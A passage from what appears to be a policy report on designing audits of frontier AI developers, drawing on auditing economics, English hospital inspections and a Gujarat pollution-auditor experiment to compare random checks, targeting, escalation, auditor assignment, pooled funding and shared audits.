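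To measure the effect of heavier audits, a separate team should examine every company in the same way, without knowing which had the heavier audits, and count the serious faults that remain. The auditors' own findings are a poor measure because heavier audits will find more faults even at a company that hasn't changed. Researchers could collect data on staff hours, release delays and survey answers at the same time. With five developers, they could probably detect a large change in these measures within a year or two. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe would be too small to detect, so that part of the calculation would still depend on judgement.

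Every company should receive a minimum level of auditing throughout, with heavier audits added on top. Otherwise, a developer might have no serious audit in the quarter when it trains its most dangerous model, just because it was randomly chosen to receive heavier audits last.

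## Audit designs that give more assurance for the same cost

The design of an audit can greatly change how much assurance a regulator gets from the same budget. A regulator should learn more if it chooses the auditor by lot, checks a random sample of the company's claims and has a second team repeat some of the tests than if it lets each developer hire its own auditor and announces every visit months ahead. However, some of these methods depend on conditions that don't yet exist in AI, such as heavy penalties and a good supply of auditors.

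### Checking only some claims

An auditor doesn't have to check everything to keep a company honest. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two parties, such as a borrower and a lender, who share a risky income that only one of them can see. Verifying what the borrower earned costs money. In his basic model, the borrower's earnings are checked whenever the borrower claims to have earned too little to pay in full. He showed that checking only some of these claims, at random, can leave both sides better off.

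Suppose a borrower earns $150 in a good year and owes $100 of it, but owes only $40 after a bad year. In a good year, an honest borrower keeps $50. A borrower who falsely claims a bad year keeps $110 if nobody checks and nothing if somebody does. If π is the probability of a check, lying doesn't pay on average when:

(1 − π) × $110 < $50

The lender therefore needs to check only 55 per cent of the claims. If it could also fine a liar $100, it would need to check only 29 per cent. Townsend suggests that if getting caught is bad enough for the borrower, the probability of a check could fall almost to zero.

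*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) similarly finds that, in very general circumstances, a government that can observe incomes only at a cost should audit some tax returns at random and reward the people whose returns turn out to be truthful. A reward that only honest people can collect makes lying less attractive without more audits. An AI regulator could refund part of a developer's audit fee after a clean spot check, which might also reduce the kind of resentment that seems to follow some clean tax audits.

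How much checking a regulator can safely skip depends on the penalty. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* deals with offenders who may pretend to be too poor to pay a fine. The best penalty for that lie is:

penalty for lying = fine for the offence ÷ probability of an audit

If the fine is $1 million and the authority audits one offender in five, the penalty for lying should be $5 million, which is more than Illinois's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation. The formula comes from a model of hidden wealth, but much the same reasoning applies to a developer that hides a breach.

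An auditor could check a random sample of a developer's safety claims. If a developer makes 200 claims and each takes 20 hours to check, checking them all takes 4,000 hours and checking 40 takes 800. A sample of 40 gives each claim a one in five chance of being checked, so a false claim that earns the company $10 million stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds $50 million, provided the auditor recognises every false claim in the sample. If the auditor recognises only three in ten, the penalty has to exceed about $167 million.

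Random checks are better at deterring lies than at finding mistakes. No penalty will make a company repair a safeguard it doesn't know is broken, and an auditor who samples one safeguard in five will miss the broken one four times out of five. Sampling therefore suits routine claims, while the few safeguards whose failure could be catastrophic need checking every time. If the checks deter lying, most will find nothing, and the regulator will have to keep carrying them out despite proposals to cancel them to save money.

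Unannounced checks can improve an audit at little extra cost. *Accounting for failure* quotes one person who said that English hospitals rolled out the red carpet for inspectors while "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". Unannounced visits helped to counter this. An AI developer's auditor could check without notice whether the safety filters on a live model match the ones the company showed in its last audit.

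### Sending auditors where the risk seems highest

Random checks use inspectors' time on places where nothing is wrong, so regulators often try to predict where the problems are. English law requires the Care Quality Commission (CQC) to do this, according to *Wisdom of patients*, and a planned budget cut of 13 per cent gave it another reason to do so.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) tested the CQC's predictions for hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, in *Intelligent Monitoring?*. The CQC calculated a risk score for each trust by giving it zero, one or two points on each of about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. The researchers compared these scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave in 103 later inspections. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors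 rated it "inadequate" or "requires improvement".

| CQC's prediction | Performing well | Performing poorly | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The predictions were right 49 times out of 103, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The score was a little better at picking out the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts inadequate, and six of these were among the 27 in the highest risk band. A random choice of 27 would have included three or four inadequate trusts on average, so the score probably contained some information. But a regulator that visited only the 27 trusts in the highest band would have missed seven of the 13 inadequate ones. As a prediction of which trusts were inadequate, the band was right for 72.8 per cent of trusts, whereas predicting that none were inadequate would have been right for 87 per cent.

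Griffiths and colleagues couldn't tell why the score failed. The CQC gave every indicator equal weight, so the useful ones may have been obscured by the rest. Most of the data described whole trusts, which can hide one bad hospital. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or inspectors may have noticed things the data can't capture. The CQC might have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect first, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

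Targeting also saves little when nearly every trust needs an inspection, and about four in five of these trusts were performing poorly. Griffiths and colleagues suggest the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or choose trusts at random.

Targeting worked much better for the pollution regulator in Gujarat, perhaps because it had visited many of the factories and measured their pollution itself. A risk score for AI developers would probably perform more like the CQC's, because there are only a few developers and no past catastrophes to test the score against. Much of the data would also come from the developers, who would soon learn which numbers to improve.

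An AI auditor who follows up specific suspicions can add a few random checks to test whether the suspicions help find faults. If 20 targeted checks find six serious faults and ten random checks find three, the suspicions did no better than chance. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models an authority that can audit only some of the people who ask it for a share of something, and finds that the best scheme includes targeted random audits. An AI auditor with little time could similarly pick at random from the releases that staff had objected to.

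### Starting gently and escalating

A regulator can also adjust how closely it examines a company based on the company's conduct. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe this approach as a pyramid. The regulator does most of its work at the base, where it advises and persuades. A company that doesn't respond gets a warning, then fines, then criminal penalties, and at the top it loses its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

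This approach saves money because persuasion is cheap and many companies never need anything more. It should also limit crowding out, since the regulator doesn't treat a company as a suspect until it has a reason to. The sanctions at the top of the pyramid matter even if the regulator rarely uses them, because companies listen more carefully to advice from a regulator that could close them down. The harshest penalty in the Illinois law is a fine that a frontier developer could easily afford.

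The bigger problem for AI is that the approach assumes everyone survives the first breach. If a restaurant fails a hygiene inspection, a few customers may get ill, and the inspector comes back more often. Suppose each of five AI developers commits one serious breach before the regulator tightens its oversight, and one such breach in twenty ends in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

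1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

Relaxing oversight after good conduct has a similar weakness. A developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, and a developer that is ten times safer has a 99.5 per cent chance. Five years without a disaster therefore give the regulator almost no evidence about which kind of developer it is dealing with.

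Responsive regulation could still work for AI if the regulator responded to early signs of trouble, such as missing logs, failed safeguard tests and refusals to let an engineer talk to an auditor, instead of waiting for harm. These signs are common enough to learn from. The regulator would also have to start with a serious audit of every frontier developer, which is much stricter than the light oversight that responsive regulation usually starts with. It could then relax its checks on matters that an auditor can verify directly, such as record-keeping, but keep testing for the most dangerous capabilities however good the company's track record was.

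### Who hires the auditor

All these designs assume that auditors report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested that assumption in Gujarat, at the same time as the experiment on inspection frequency (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send pollution readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, firms could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they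 reported.

The researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories by assigning each one an auditor at random and paying the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat, or "back-check", a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

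| Result | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for particulates that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were above it. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

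Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely high readings at factories outside the arrangement explain part of the average difference, and capping those readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers give good reasons to believe the high readings were genuine.

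Each new audit cost nearly twice as much as an old one, not counting the back-checks. The new audits were still better value, because the old ones produced false reports and the state would have learned no more by buying two of them for the same money.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, a factory could still pay for a false report. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the measurements. The pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

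Illinois will also let developers choose and pay their auditors, so a strict auditor could lose next year's contract. A similar worry about not being invited back affected METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor who demands the least.

Back-checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, which would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the scheme would have to allow for some differences between the two teams' results. Assigning auditors at random is harder with so few evaluators, because a biosecurity specialist might be sent to examine training logs. A regulator could instead choose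 at random among the teams qualified for each subject.

An auditor's other business can also affect its honesty. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) analysed millions of vehicle emissions tests in a state that had outsourced them to private companies. These companies had reasons to be lenient, but those that sold certain combinations of products and services or governed themselves in certain ways were less so. An AI evaluator that also helps a developer debug its training runs has more to lose from writing a critical report than one that only audits.

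### A common fund for AI assessors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company it audited. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this case to argue that AI companies should pay into a common fund. Each might give 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

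This would easily raise enough money for the audits discussed here. If an audit by eight people over four months costs about $2 million, even the smallest contribution would pay for five. Keeping the fund independent is harder, because if companies can stop contributing whenever they like, its managers may become as reluctant to offend them as an auditor hired directly by the companies. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need a law.

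Rotating assessors means starting again with a new team, whereas AAL-3 auditors stay for several years. A compromise could be to replace a third of the team each year, so that some members know the company and others have no attachment to it.

### Keeping up with changing models

Audits can find faults sooner if they take place soon after the events that create them. Suppose a developer releases three models a year, nine in ten of its new faults arrive with a release, and a review after each release finds those faults within a week. With one annual audit and three release reviews, the average fault would last about three and a half weeks. With four audits spread evenly over the year, it would last about six.

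If a company decides what counts as a release, it could divide a large change into several small updates, none of which triggers a review. The regulator would need a trigger that the company can't easily avoid, such as a certain amount of additional training. It would also need some evaluators in reserve, because rival developers often release models in the same month, which could leave the few qualified teams with more work than they can handle.

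Automated checks suit anything that changes daily and that software can recognise, such as the settings of a safety filter. Once the tool exists, each further check costs almost nothing. In the model of offenders who hide their wealth, the optimal probability of an audit rises as audits get cheaper, and it reaches 100 per cent when they are cheap enough. An auditor therefore has little reason to check only a sample when software can check everything.

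The expensive part of automated monitoring is reviewing the alerts. If a tool reads a million records of AI agents' work each day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to check 1,000 false alarms a day, perhaps to find a single real problem. The developer also controls the computers and could hide some of them from the tool. Auditors could check for this by comparing the tool's records with the developer's electricity and computing bills.

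A company may allow a deeper audit if the auditor's access is secure, although secure access doesn't make the audit cheaper. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and outside security testers under carefully controlled terms. But an auditor who works only on the company's devices risks being shown false records. Checking a sample against records kept elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's, would reduce that risk.

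### One audit for several governments

A developer could save a lot of staff time if several governments accepted the same audit. Sharing records might reduce the staff time for three audits from 3,000 hours to 1,600. The total would be 1,200 if the second and third governments instead accepted the first's 1,000-hour audit and each asked for only 100 extra hours on its own rules.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. These regulators had decades of experience with similar standards to build on. AI rules still require different kinds of assessment. The Illinois audit examines whether a company followed its own framework, while evaluators under the European Union's Code of Practice assess the model. The audit and the model evaluation could use each other's evidence, but one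 could not replace the other.

A shared audit also removes the chance for another auditor to find a fault that the first one missed. Replacing three independent audits with one would not be worthwhile unless the governments used much of the saved effort to make that audit deeper. They would also need a common standard for auditors, or developers would get their audits wherever the auditors were most lenient.

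### What is in use

Few of these designs apply to frontier AI developers yet.

| Design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random checks | Proposed, for example as samples of training and testing logs at AAL-2 |
| Risk-based targeting | Partly in use, since evaluators concentrate on subjects agreed with each company |
| Responsive regulation | Only in fines: the Illinois and New York laws set higher maximums for repeat violations |
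| Assigned auditors, back-checks and pooled funding | Proposed |
| Reviews after releases or incidents | In use voluntarily, as in tests before release and the Hugging Face investigation |
| Automated checks | Developers monitor their own systems, and METR can see some of OpenAI's records; continuous checks by outsiders are a proposal |
| Secure access | In use, through company devices and supervised visits; AI summaries of secret material are a proposal |
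| One audit for several governments | Not in use, since the only American audit mandate starts in 2028 |

The designs furthest along are mostly ones a company can offer on its own terms. Assigned auditors, unannounced checks and independent payment would take some control away from the company, so they will probably require a law or a binding contract.
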